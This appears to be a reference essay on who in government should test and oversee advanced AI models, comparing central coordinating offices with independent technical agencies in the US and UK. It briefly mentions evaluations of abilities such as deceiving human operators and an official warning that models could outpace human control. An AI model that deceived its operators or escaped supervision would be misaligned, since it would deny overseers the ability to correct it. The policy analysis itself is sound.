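# Central coordinating offices and specialist technical bodies in AI oversight

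## Coordinating offices, technical bodies and the parts of evaluation authority

AI oversight is the work governments do to find out what advanced AI models can do, judge the dangers and decide whether to act. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models, which can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same skills could help someone break into a hospital's network or make a chemical weapon. To find out how much a given model would help, a government must either test it or trust the company's own tests, and it must give the job to some part of the state. That may be an office close to the president or prime minister, or a body of scientists and engineers several steps further away. The United States and Britain have both, and in 2026 each moved its testers closer to the head of government.

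### Two kinds of public body

A coordinating office is a unit at the centre of government, close to the head of government, that aligns the work of several departments. A specialist technical body is a public organisation that hires mainly for technical knowledge and whose main work is testing, setting standards or regulating in one field. The two differ in where they sit, whom they hire, what they can order, and who can dismiss their heads.

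A pure coordinating office works alongside the leader, employs policy advisers and staff on loan from departments, and can order almost nothing itself. The leader can dismiss its head at will. A pure technical body is separate from the leader's office, employs chemists, statisticians or security researchers, and has legal power over companies. Its head keeps the job even when politicians dislike the findings.

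In *Foundations for the future*, a study of how to build institutions for governing AI, Stix (2021) describes a "coordinator" as an institution that helps others synchronise work they are already doing. She distinguishes this role from those of analyser, developer and investigator. A coordinator can prevent duplicated effort and give its members a fairly neutral place to reach agreement, but it tends to favour members with the most resources and slows down as it takes on more subjects. Stix's examples are mostly international, such as the United Nations, where the coordinator has no political agenda of its own. A White House office works for a politician, so it lacks this neutrality, but it would probably still slow down as it took on more subjects.

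### Where existing bodies fall on the scale

Real bodies mix the four features, so a scale is more useful than two categories. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is near the coordinating end. Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* section and the one after it, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director's main function is to give advice. The director also helps review research budgets and assists the President in coordinating federal research. These sections have no rule on dismissal, which leaves that decision to the President.

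Congress created OSTP by law in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the previous arrangement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). The office reported an estimated 33 full-time posts for the 2022 financial year, but a staff list from October 2022 had 136 names. Civil servants on loan from other agencies, academics on temporary assignment and fellows often paid by outside foundations probably make up most of the difference. A coordinating office can therefore have many scientists while relying on other institutions to supply many of them.

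The National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, holds a similar post. The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section places the director in the Executive Office of the President, to serve "at the pleasure of the President", and leaves the authority of department heads unchanged. *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* (DeBacker, 2021) explains that the director can recommend changes to an agency's cybersecurity budget but cannot require them. The President may, however, delegate some presidential powers to the director, because the Senate confirms the post. The director therefore has almost no statutory power to give orders, though delegation could add a good deal, and the office's influence depends on the director's standing with the President.

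Britain's Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, became a harder case in July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet with an AI Taskforce inside it. He also broke up the science department and moved its AI testers to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced. Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, leads it day to day, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

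Those testers are the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is the best-known safety institute, a specialist technical body that tests advanced AI models, usually without power to compel developers. The term also covers bodies with "security" or "standards" in their names. AISI hires researchers, which puts it towards the technical end, and its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it "is not a regulator". It is now in the same department as the Taskforce, and Jade Leung is both AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

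The American safety institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (hereafter CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff and work are those of a technical body, but its head has no more job security than a presidential aide. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of getting it. The centre still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

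The EU AI Office has more legal authority than CAISI but is no more remote from political leaders, since it is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's AI Act provides for the Office to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, and for the Commission to fine them.

Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are at the far end. The FDA's physicians, chemists and statisticians review evidence on new drugs, and a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it. But the FDA's commissioner, like the National Cyber Director, serves at the President's pleasure. A government can therefore give a body power over companies without protecting it from politicians.

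### What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Testers pick a skill that matters, write tasks that require it and score the model's attempts, often against the scores of human novices or experts. To measure hacking ability, they might give the model a copy of a company network and count how many steps of an attack it completes. AISI's founding document listed four areas for early work: skills that help people misuse AI, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators.

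A good score shows that the model has the skill, but a bad score may only mean that the testers set the task up poorly or gave the model too few tools or too little time. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that evaluators can underestimate a system, and said that AISI would not declare any model "safe".

All this requires access to the model, which is harder to get than access to the products tested in older fields. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, can buy a car from a dealer. Testers can't buy an AI model before its release, because it normally exists only on computers that its developer controls. After release, anyone can put questions to the public version, but that version usually has safeguards that make it refuse the requests a tester needs to make, and a refusal reveals little about the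 underlying skill. Testers would rather have a version with the safeguards removed, along with technical help from the developer. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, which solves the access problem, but too late for a pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing before release.

A government can get such access if the developer agrees or a law requires it. Otherwise, officials have to rely on the companies' own results, which, according to the UK government, no outsider could verify in 2023. Developers also need governments for tests that bear on national security, such as those for weapons knowledge, because these tests draw on secrets that only governments hold.

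### The seven powers

Evaluation authority is the set of powers over this whole process. It has seven parts, and a different person or body can hold each one.

1. Setting thresholds means fixing the level of measured ability at which a model becomes subject to extra scrutiny or safeguards. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (the US signals intelligence agency) decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model".

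2. Obtaining access means getting to use the model, preferably before the public does. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with major developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The June order provides for a further voluntary scheme, under which the government could have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.

3. Designing tests means choosing the skill, writing the tasks and settling how to score them. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. Scale made it through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

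4. Running tests means carrying them out on a particular model. The designers need not do this themselves. Under an agreement that NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes, CAISI helps to develop methods and tools with which other federal agencies can measure the AI systems they buy.

5. Interpreting results means turning scores into a judgement about danger. On 29 November 2026 AISI warned the Prime Minister that, if nothing changes, models could gain abilities more quickly than people learn to supervise and restrain them, while stressing how uncertain it was. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives the transcript. AISI also judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human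 control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

6. Publishing means deciding what outsiders get to see. The Prime Minister's office put out the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) within a day of its date, and the institute posted it too, over the names of its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. CAISI, by contrast, stopped making its reports on AI systems public, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

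7. Deciding what follows means choosing whether to restrict a model, demand changes, warn people or do nothing. Burnham responded to AISI's letter with four principles to put before the G20 group of large economies, one of them that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively. AISI itself has no say over whether a company releases a model, and the June order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models in the United States.

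One American agency holds most of these powers for crash tests. For AI, the federal government has divided them among an intelligence agency, a small centre in the Commerce Department, a private contractor and the White House, and access and release both still depend on the developers. The powers also differ in importance. A body without access has nothing to test, while one that cannot publish depends on its superiors to pass on its findings.

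### Three positions on who should hold them

Some people want a central office close to the president or prime minister to run oversight, because it can get departments and companies to act. Others would give the job to an independent agency with its own law, its own experts and a head whom politicians cannot easily remove. A third group would separate technical assessment from political decisions, so that specialists establish what a model can do and elected leaders decide how to respond and answer for that decision.

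Of the parts of evaluation authority, influence and independence clash most openly, and CAISI has become the test case. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House's science and cyber directors. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that they feared officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others expected the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and both groups could be right.

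The three groups also disagree about whether people skilled enough to test these models will work in an office whose priorities change with each leader. They disagree about legal power too, since voluntary access lasts only as long as the companies find it convenient. They also differ over speed, and AISI warned in its letter that companies are already using AI to build their next models. A president can sign an order much faster than a legislature can pass a statute, but a successor can revoke the order just as quickly, while a statute is much harder to undo.

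## The case for running AI oversight from the centre of government

The OECD's *Steering from the Centre of Government in Times of Complexity* defines the centre of government as the body, or group of bodies, that advises and supports the head of the executive and the council of ministers. Its jobs include setting priorities, coordinating policy across departments and managing crises. Those who want the centre to run AI oversight think AI needs all of these. They make four separate arguments, so a reader could accept the one about speed, for example, and reject the one about voters.

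### Settling disputes between departments

One AI model can matter to many departments. Suppose a company builds a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Defence officials may want to use it against adversaries, while finance officials worry about what it could do to banks. Trade officials may want the company to sell it abroad. The health department has a stake because hospitals run a lot of old software, and the police will expect criminals to get hold of the model. Each department has its own legal duties, and none can give orders to the rest. If they disagree about whether to ask the company to delay release, someone above them has to decide. Supporters of a central office conclude that this must be the head of government or a person acting for them.

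The problem of divided authority among agencies is older than AI. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, use the phrase "shared regulatory space" for fields in which Congress has given several agencies overlapping or adjoining powers. They quote President Obama's complaint that the Interior Department looked after salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. Congress sometimes divides powers as a compromise, to serve different groups of constituents, or to keep one function independent, and sometimes does so by accident. Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies would solve the problem, so they examine tools for getting separate agencies to work together.

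The mildest tool is a duty to consult, which Congress can make stronger or weaker. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must ask the agriculture and health secretaries for their views on pesticide rules and, if they answer in time, publish their comments with its response. The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste until the EPA agrees. Agencies also sign agreements with one another, though courts generally cannot enforce them. Two agencies can also write a rule jointly. The White House budget office reviews important draft rules and sends them to other agencies for comment. Freeman and Rossi were unsure how much effort the office put into coordination and noted that an agency may already have decided what to do by the time of this review.

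Agreements between agencies can fail even when one agency has the lead. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate federal permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and companies still had to go from one agency to the next. The Obama administration reopened the matter, and a White House environmental council took part in months of negotiation. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement with deadlines and a single combined review.

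Joint rules can work better, as they did for cars. The EPA sets emissions standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets fuel economy standards. Their laws conflicted because the highway agency could let carmakers pay fines instead of complying and the EPA could not. Staff from the two agencies met regularly, often daily, and produced one programme with a special route for small manufacturers. Freeman and Rossi conclude that agencies can write joint rules without strong central authority when both expect to gain and there are few obstacles, but that they need an "ultimate arbiter" when conflict is high.

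That supports the argument for the centre only when departments cannot settle a dispute themselves, and the arbiter need not be a president. In financial regulation, Congress gave that role to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee made up mostly of regulators. Freeman had worked on some of these cases as a White House adviser, so she knew them well, but the job may also have made her sympathetic to the White House.

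The recent US experience with CAISI fits the argument fairly well. Around April 2026, according to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited the White House's science and cyber directors to manage the centre jointly with him. The complaint about coordination and the plan to move officials to the White House followed six months later. Supporters of central control could reasonably say that nobody had been in charge under joint management.

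The main objection is that leaders have very little time. The OECD warns that centres of government face growing responsibilities and increasing pressure. A dispute about a model may have to wait while the leader deals with a war or a budget, and the company may release the model in the meantime. Supporters reply that a deputy can settle most cases and refer only the worst to the leader, although this works only if departments do what the deputy asks.

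### Getting departments to act

Central offices often have little formal power, yet departments tend to listen to them. Supporters attribute this to the leader's power over departments. A US president can dismiss the heads of executive agencies, shapes their budget requests and decides whose problems get attention. Freeman and Rossi write that officials resist a president "at their political peril", and that White House advisers with no statutory authority can still do a lot to bring agencies into line, partly through small favours such as lunch at the White House or time with the chief of staff. If they are right, AI testers who work near the leader should find it easier to get staff, money and answers from other departments than testers in a small unit within a department.

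In 2026, some people argued that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Two former government officials had said that CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press story that reported this hope, carried by ABC News, does not name anyone who holds it. The centre does need money, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more funding and support. A president's interest helps an agency's request, but Congress decides how much the agency gets.

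The British government made a similar case when it set up its AI Taskforce in July 2026. The Cabinet Office cited the Vaccines Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic as proof of what an "empowered unit" answerable to the prime minister could do. Lord Vallance, who chairs the new Taskforce, reports directly to the prime minister, and the AI minister attends Cabinet. The comparison is limited, because almost everyone in government wanted vaccines quickly, whereas oversight sometimes means asking a company to wait when some ministers will want it to go ahead.

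Central influence also has limits. Officials who dislike an instruction can stall, leak it to the press or appeal to Congress, as EPA staff did when they resisted President Reagan's appointees.

A more serious worry is that the centre will use its influence for whatever the leader wants, and leaders usually want the economic benefits of AI. The British Taskforce's job is to promote growth and get public services to use AI, and the government moved AISI into the same office. Testers there may have to report problems with a model to colleagues whose job is to spread the technology. In Washington, the Associated Press described Trump's approach to AI safety as outwardly hands-off, so testers may get little support for strict oversight from being close to him.

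Supporters can answer that this conflict exists almost anywhere in government. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has the job of promoting American business. Central control also does not always favour industry. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), Elena Kagan, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later became a Supreme Court justice, compares Clinton with Reagan. Reagan's budget office used its review of draft rules to weaken or delay regulation, while Clinton pushed agencies to do more about tobacco, guns and health care. Her comparison shows that the direction of central control depends on the leader, which will not reassure testers whose leader does not want to hear about risks.

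### Answering to voters

Kagan's article is best known for defending what she calls "presidential administration", in which the president treats agencies' work as part of his own programme. Clinton did this by having his budget office review draft rules, sending agency heads written orders, and announcing the results to the public as his own.

Kagan's argument from accountability is that more presidential control makes agencies more responsive to the public. Laws leave agencies a lot of discretion, and nobody elects the officials who exercise it. Voters can reward or punish only what they can see, and they see a president much more clearly than the head of a bureau. A president also answers to the whole country, while career staff have no voters, interest groups speak for their members, and the congressional committees that oversee agencies seldom represent the nation as a whole.

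Kagan puts more weight on a president's incentives after an election than on the election itself, since the result rarely shows what voters thought about any one policy. A president who wants re-election, a friendly successor or a good name in history has reason to keep watching public opinion. She concedes that a single regulatory decision will usually count for little in the public's overall judgement. AI may be an exception if a model that the government has tested goes on to cause a disaster, because voters will want to know who allowed its release.

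The argument is somewhat weaker in Britain, where voters elect members of parliament rather than a prime minister. But members of parliament can question a prime minister in person, as a committee did with Burnham in November.

All this depends on people knowing what the centre of government did, and the American record on that is poor. The White House settled a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI's informal reporting arrangement has a similar defect. If its officials formally work for the Commerce Department but take requests from the White House, outsiders cannot tell who decided to hold back a report.

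Kagan criticises Reagan's White House for trying to hide its part in agency decisions, and writes that a president whose role stays hidden has more freedom to favour narrow interests. She wants presidents to give their orders openly and take responsibility for them. She also argues that presidents find it hard to hide anything for long, and Reagan's critics did turn his reviews into a public controversy. In 2026, reporters similarly learned of both the unpublished framework and the arrangement at CAISI. But voters who know that a framework exists still cannot judge whether it is any good while it is unpublished. Defenders of central oversight could add that some tests draw on military secrets, which any testing body would have to protect. That would justify withholding particular tasks and results, and perhaps some of the thresholds, but it is harder to see why it would justify hiding who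 makes the decisions.

### Acting in days

Supporters of the centre also point to emergencies. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, so a government that discovers a dangerous ability may have only days to limit the damage. It might need several departments to warn hospitals, protect the government's own computers and ask other developers to hold back similar models, all at the same time. A committee would have to negotiate this and a legislature would have to vote, but a president can order executive departments to start. Negotiation can be slow. In the case of the power-line agreement, the agencies needed four years and two attempts to agree on a combined review after Congress gave its instruction in 2005.

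Kagan traces this argument back to Alexander Hamilton, who wanted an executive capable of "decision" and "dispatch". She uses his word "energy" for the ability to change policy quickly across many fields. A president is one person with authority over the whole executive branch, while Congress works through committees and often deadlocks. In her account, large agencies also tend to keep doing what they have always done. Freeman and Rossi agree that a president can usually act more easily than Congress, and note that presidential orders often name what each agency must produce and by when. Trump's June order on AI, for example, provided for a cyber threshold without waiting for a new law.

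Kagan wrote mainly about ordinary regulation in a period of deadlock, so her argument supports emergency powers only indirectly. An office that can act within days can also make bad decisions that quickly, and Kagan acknowledges the opposing American tradition, dating back to James Madison, that treats friction between branches as a protection against tyranny and instability.

Acting quickly also requires people who already know what to do, and many of a leader's advisers leave when the leader does. A crisis in the first month of a new administration could reach a White House whose AI staff have only just started. Supporters can reply that much of the centre is more permanent. Most of the White House budget office's hundreds of staff are career civil servants, as are most officials in Britain's Cabinet Office.

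Distance from the White House has not given CAISI much continuity either. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). His predecessor had lasted only days, and in November the head of CAISI's parent institute was still doubling as acting director. This turnover is evidence against the view that technical bodies are stable by nature, but it is weaker evidence against creating an agency with its own law and a protected head, because CAISI had neither.

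### The limits that Kagan set

Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021), a post on an environmental law blog, raises a different problem. White House staff know less than agency experts about subjects such as air pollution and endangered species, so central control can push aside both expertise and the laws that agencies are supposed to carry out. The same could easily happen with AI. A political adviser may be able to read a summary of test results but not know whether the testers gave the model enough time or the right tools.

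Kagan accepts part of this. She thinks agency experts have no special claim to make the value judgements that most policy decisions involve. She also thinks presidents have some incentive to use expertise, because the public blames them for failures, and observes that they and their staff rarely "think enough, know enough, or care enough" about technical questions to interfere with them. Still, she sees "no good reason" for a president to displace or ignore purely scientific findings. She wants the president to have a strong role where the science is uncertain and public interests compete.

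By that standard, testers should measure how many steps of a cyberattack a model can complete, and the president may decide how much danger the country should accept. A capability threshold involves both kinds of question, so Kagan would probably let the president help set it.

Kagan's argument is harder to apply to decisions about a single company. She would bar presidents from directing prosecutions, and she reaches much the same conclusion about agency adjudication, in which an agency decides an individual case. She gave adjudication only a few paragraphs, and scholars are still working out what her argument means for it. Pierce (2026), written for a symposium on how well her article has lasted, begins with a long discussion of the subject. Deciding whether one company may release one model looks a lot like adjudication. Kagan's argument therefore gives the centre good grounds for setting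 general rules about dangerous models, but much weaker grounds for ruling on a particular developer's product.

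## The case for an independent technical agency

If a president should not rule on a single company's model, someone else must, and one option is an agency of specialists whom politicians cannot easily dismiss. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a British regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development, working from broad principles so that it could adapt.

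The general idea is more than a century old. Justice Neil Gorsuch tells its history in an opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. Woodrow Wilson wrote admiringly of Prussia's civil service in 1887, and the legal scholar James Landis argued in 1938 that modern laws needed technical experts to carry them out. Gorsuch has little sympathy for this tradition, and quotes Wilson calling the people "selfish, ignorant, timid, stubborn, or foolish". Supporters today can argue for expert agencies without sharing Wilson's contempt for voters.

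### Expertise and lasting promises

Testers get better with practice. Someone who has worked on several generations of models learns to tell a weak model from a badly designed test, and can compare a new model with older ones if the agency has kept its tasks and records. AI companies can usually pay such people more than a government can, so an agency has to offer them something else, perhaps job security, good colleagues and a career path in which researchers can be promoted without becoming managers. A president's office cannot easily offer this because its staff change regularly.

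Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would make CAISI more stable and so help it attract talent. But the article also says CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. CAISI hired them without a statute, so stability may matter more for keeping such people than for recruiting them, though it is too early to tell.

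Supporters also argue that an independent agency makes a government's promises more believable. Suppose a government promises to hold back any model that could help an amateur make a chemical weapon. If a domestic company then builds one just as a foreign rival prepares to release something similar, ministers have a strong reason to make an exception. Companies that expect exceptions will spend less on safeguards.

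Governments face the same temptation with interest rates, which a leader may want to cut before an election, so many countries leave them to a central bank. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in her *Slaughter* dissent that witnesses in 1935 warned Congress against letting the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, become a tool of the governing party. Companies have more reason to prepare for a rule if the agency will still apply it under the next government. The comparison with central banks is imperfect because the aim of stable prices can last for decades, while a capability threshold may be out of date within a year. A law could name the harms to prevent and let the agency revise the measurements, though companies would then know less about what to prepare for.

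### Reputation and trust

The FDA is the standard example of an agency that gets power from its reputation. It has a legal veto over new drugs, but its influence extends much further. It has fewer resources than most government agencies, yet it shapes how researchers run clinical trials around the world, and regulators in dozens of countries model themselves on it. In *Reputation and Power*, a history of the agency, Carpenter (2007; published as a book in 2010) argues that this influence exists because people believe the agency protects patients and gets the science right, and because drug companies fear it. Companies and doctors therefore often change their behaviour without waiting for an order.

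In the Harvard Gazette interview *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter says the event that did most to build this reputation was FDA officer Frances Kelsey's refusal to let the drug thalidomide onto the American market. In Europe and Australia, where companies sold it, thousands of children had irreversible birth defects. Americans could see from other countries what Kelsey had spared them. AI testers may never get such a clear demonstration, because developers often release a model in many countries at once. If a delay prevents a disaster in all of them, nobody sees what would have happened.

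*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as the beliefs that several audiences hold about its abilities, intentions, history and mission, and connects it with autonomy, an agency's freedom to act on its own judgement. An AI agency's audiences would include politicians, developers, outside researchers and foreign governments. If they all trusted the agency, overruling it would hurt a president politically. An agency can have this protection without any legal guarantee, as with the FDA, whose commissioner the President can dismiss at will.

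The FDA is weaker evidence that reputation can replace legal power, because it has had both, and Carpenter thinks each strengthened the other. Its influence abroad also owes a lot to the size of the American drug market, which is the largest in the world and which companies need the agency's approval to enter. AISI is a closer test because it cannot compel anyone. According to Transformer, documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. That suggests developers take AISI seriously, but AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, so it may find more.

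Trust matters especially in AI testing, because outsiders can seldom repeat the tests and so have to judge the testers. If a president's staff can edit reports, even an honest favourable report is less convincing, because readers cannot be sure that an unfavourable one would have appeared. Foreign readers have more reason for doubt, because CAISI tests foreign models as well as American ones. Other governments will discount a report that a Chinese model is dangerous if they suspect that officials edited it to help American exporters.

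### How the law can protect an agency

A body has statutory footing when a law establishes it and its powers, so that a president or minister alone cannot abolish it. Without such a law, a government can easily move, rename or redirect a body, as the Trump administration did when it renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. But a statute does not protect the people who run the body, so legislators have added other safeguards.

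A fixed term gives an agency's head a set number of years in the job, preferably more than a president gets. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, have seven-year terms, and Federal Reserve governors have fourteen-year terms. Long terms let leaders learn the subject and continue a policy after an election. Staggered terms also keep a new president from filling every seat at once.

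If officials can be removed only for cause, the president needs a good reason to dismiss them. The FTC Act allows removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a disagreement about policy is not enough. Sotomayor argues that the other protections depend on this one. A president who can dismiss commissioners without cause can cut short their fixed terms, get round a rule on party balance by firing the other party's members, or reduce a commission to its chair.

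If an agency funds itself through fees or other income, politicians cannot punish an unwelcome finding by cutting its budget. The Federal Reserve, for example, covers its costs from its own earnings. But an agency that depends on fees from AI companies may become reluctant to upset them.

The right to publish lets an agency release findings without asking permission. Testers may need this more than anything else, because the president's staff can easily silence even a director with complete job security if every report needs their approval. But a director who has this right without job security may be fired after using it once.

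### Who decides how much protection an agency gets

Politicians choose among these devices for political reasons. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), the political scientist David Lewis examines American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He argues that presidents want agencies they can control, while Congress is more likely to protect a new agency from presidential control when its majority opposes the president. Presidents can often avoid this dispute by creating an agency through an executive order or a reorganisation, and agencies created this way tend to have less protection. CAISI, which the executive branch set up inside a department, fits this pattern. Lewis also finds that well-protected agencies survive longer, which supports the argument about lasting promises.

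Terry Moe, another political scientist, is more pessimistic. He concludes in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that American bureaucracy is "not designed to be effective". Opponents of a new agency often have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for a design that will make it weak, with divided authority, slow procedures and many chances to appeal. Supporters fear that their opponents will one day run the agency, so they weaken it further with detailed rules that leave its experts little room for judgement.

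One of his cases is workplace safety. In 1970, Congress gave rules and inspections to the Labor Department, research to an institute in the health department, and appeals to a separate commission. Congress could do the same to AI oversight by creating an agency with a protected director but no right to obtain models, which would leave it independent but with very little to test.

### What protection remains in the United States

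American presidents have recently gained much more control over independent agencies. On 18 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). The order requires independent regulators to send drafts of important rules to the White House before issuing them, on the grounds that earlier presidents let such rules through without review. The White House budget director sets performance standards for the regulators' heads and can stop them spending money on particular activities, as far as the law allows. Each agency must create a post for a White House liaison, and its staff must follow the President's and Attorney General's reading of the law. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

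The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) defends the executive order's controls as a way to make agencies accountable to the American people. The order does not require agencies to clear scientific findings with the White House, so a body that published test results and made no rules would avoid the review of draft rules. Control over its spending could still hurt it badly, since a budget director can stop a series of tests without firing anyone. A later president could revoke the order.

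The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* will be much harder to reverse. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not claim that they had done anything the law counts as cause for removal. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the people who exercise it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

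The Federal Reserve is the one exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal by five votes to four, citing the national banks that Congress created in the country's early decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the justices may look for similar early precedents when they consider other agencies. It is hard to think of such a precedent for an agency that tests AI models.

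Still, the Court left some room for a body that only tests and reports. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and cited an earlier ruling that powers of "an investigative and informative nature" can count as such help. A testing body that reported to Congress might therefore keep a director protected from the president. An agency that set binding thresholds, made its own rulings against developers or sued them almost certainly could not, because the Court treats such powers as executive.

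Even the narrower option is uncertain. Roberts describes investigative powers as executive elsewhere in his opinion, and Sotomayor's list of agencies that the ruling may affect includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. The Court also did not settle whether Congress can protect officials who work under a department head. The Congressional Research Service adds that the ruling may affect the job security of ordinary civil servants. Their security could matter more to a technical agency than its director's, because its staff hold most of its expertise.

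Congress can also require Senate approval of a director, a minimum number of commissioners for a decision, or more than a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must carry out their work. A legal duty to publish test results by a deadline might survive on similar grounds, even if the president could fire the director who signed them. But extra votes and procedures can slow an agency or stop it from acting, and they closely resemble the concessions that opponents demand in Moe's account.

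*Slaughter* does not apply outside the United States. The British Parliament could establish AISI in statute and give its director a protected term, although a later Parliament could repeal both.

### Capture, narrow vision, delay and the missing mandate

*Regulating by Repute*, a law review article on Carpenter's book, reviews scholars' reasons for expecting regulators to fail. One is regulatory capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees. AI testers are at obvious risk because they need developers' help to do their work and may want jobs with them later. Legal protection against dismissal does not prevent capture. For example, Gorsuch recounts that William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to *Humphrey's Executor*, joined the FTC after losing a Senate race and had close links to timber companies that the commission had investigated.

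A leader's office can be captured too. Transformer reports that business leaders with access to the president took part in the 2026 dispute over whether to restrict two Anthropic models, while CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. Publication is probably the better defence against capture, because it lets rival companies and academics look for signs of favouritism. Carpenter's work partly supports this, since an agency with several audiences risks its standing with the others when it favours one.

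Specialists may also give too much weight to the dangers they measure. Officials who approve a harmful drug can expect public anger, but few people notice when patients die waiting for a good one, as Carpenter acknowledges some do. AI testers could likewise delay a model that would help hospitals find flaws in their software. Legislators can order an agency to consider the harm caused by delay, but chemists and security researchers have no special skill in weighing that harm against a small chance of disaster.

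Delay is a problem when companies release new models every few months. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer them, and companies may then sue. Most of these steps apply to making rules, not running tests, so an agency could test models quickly even if its rules took years. The British proposal by Ritchie and colleagues reflects the same concern, because a regulator that works from broad principles does not need a new rule for each new model. That flexibility also gives an unelected regulator more discretion, which makes questions about its democratic legitimacy harder to avoid.

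Nobody elects an independent agency, and Roberts, like Kagan, argues that voters know whom to blame when a president controls an agency. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Carpenter's book, makes the related complaint that the FDA's regulators "entrenched and extended their own power". Sotomayor answers that independent agencies were never free of elected leaders' influence. Presidents choose the FTC's chair and influence its budget, and its priorities changed from Bush to Obama, Trump and Biden. Roberts thinks that protection from the president mostly gives Congress more influence, and cites a 2001 article by Kagan in support, though Kagan joined Sotomayor's dissent.

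However, influence through budgets and appointments is slow, and voters may care a great deal about a single release. An agency with protected leaders has a weak claim to decide for voters how much danger to accept for a useful model.

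## The case for separating technical assessment from political decision

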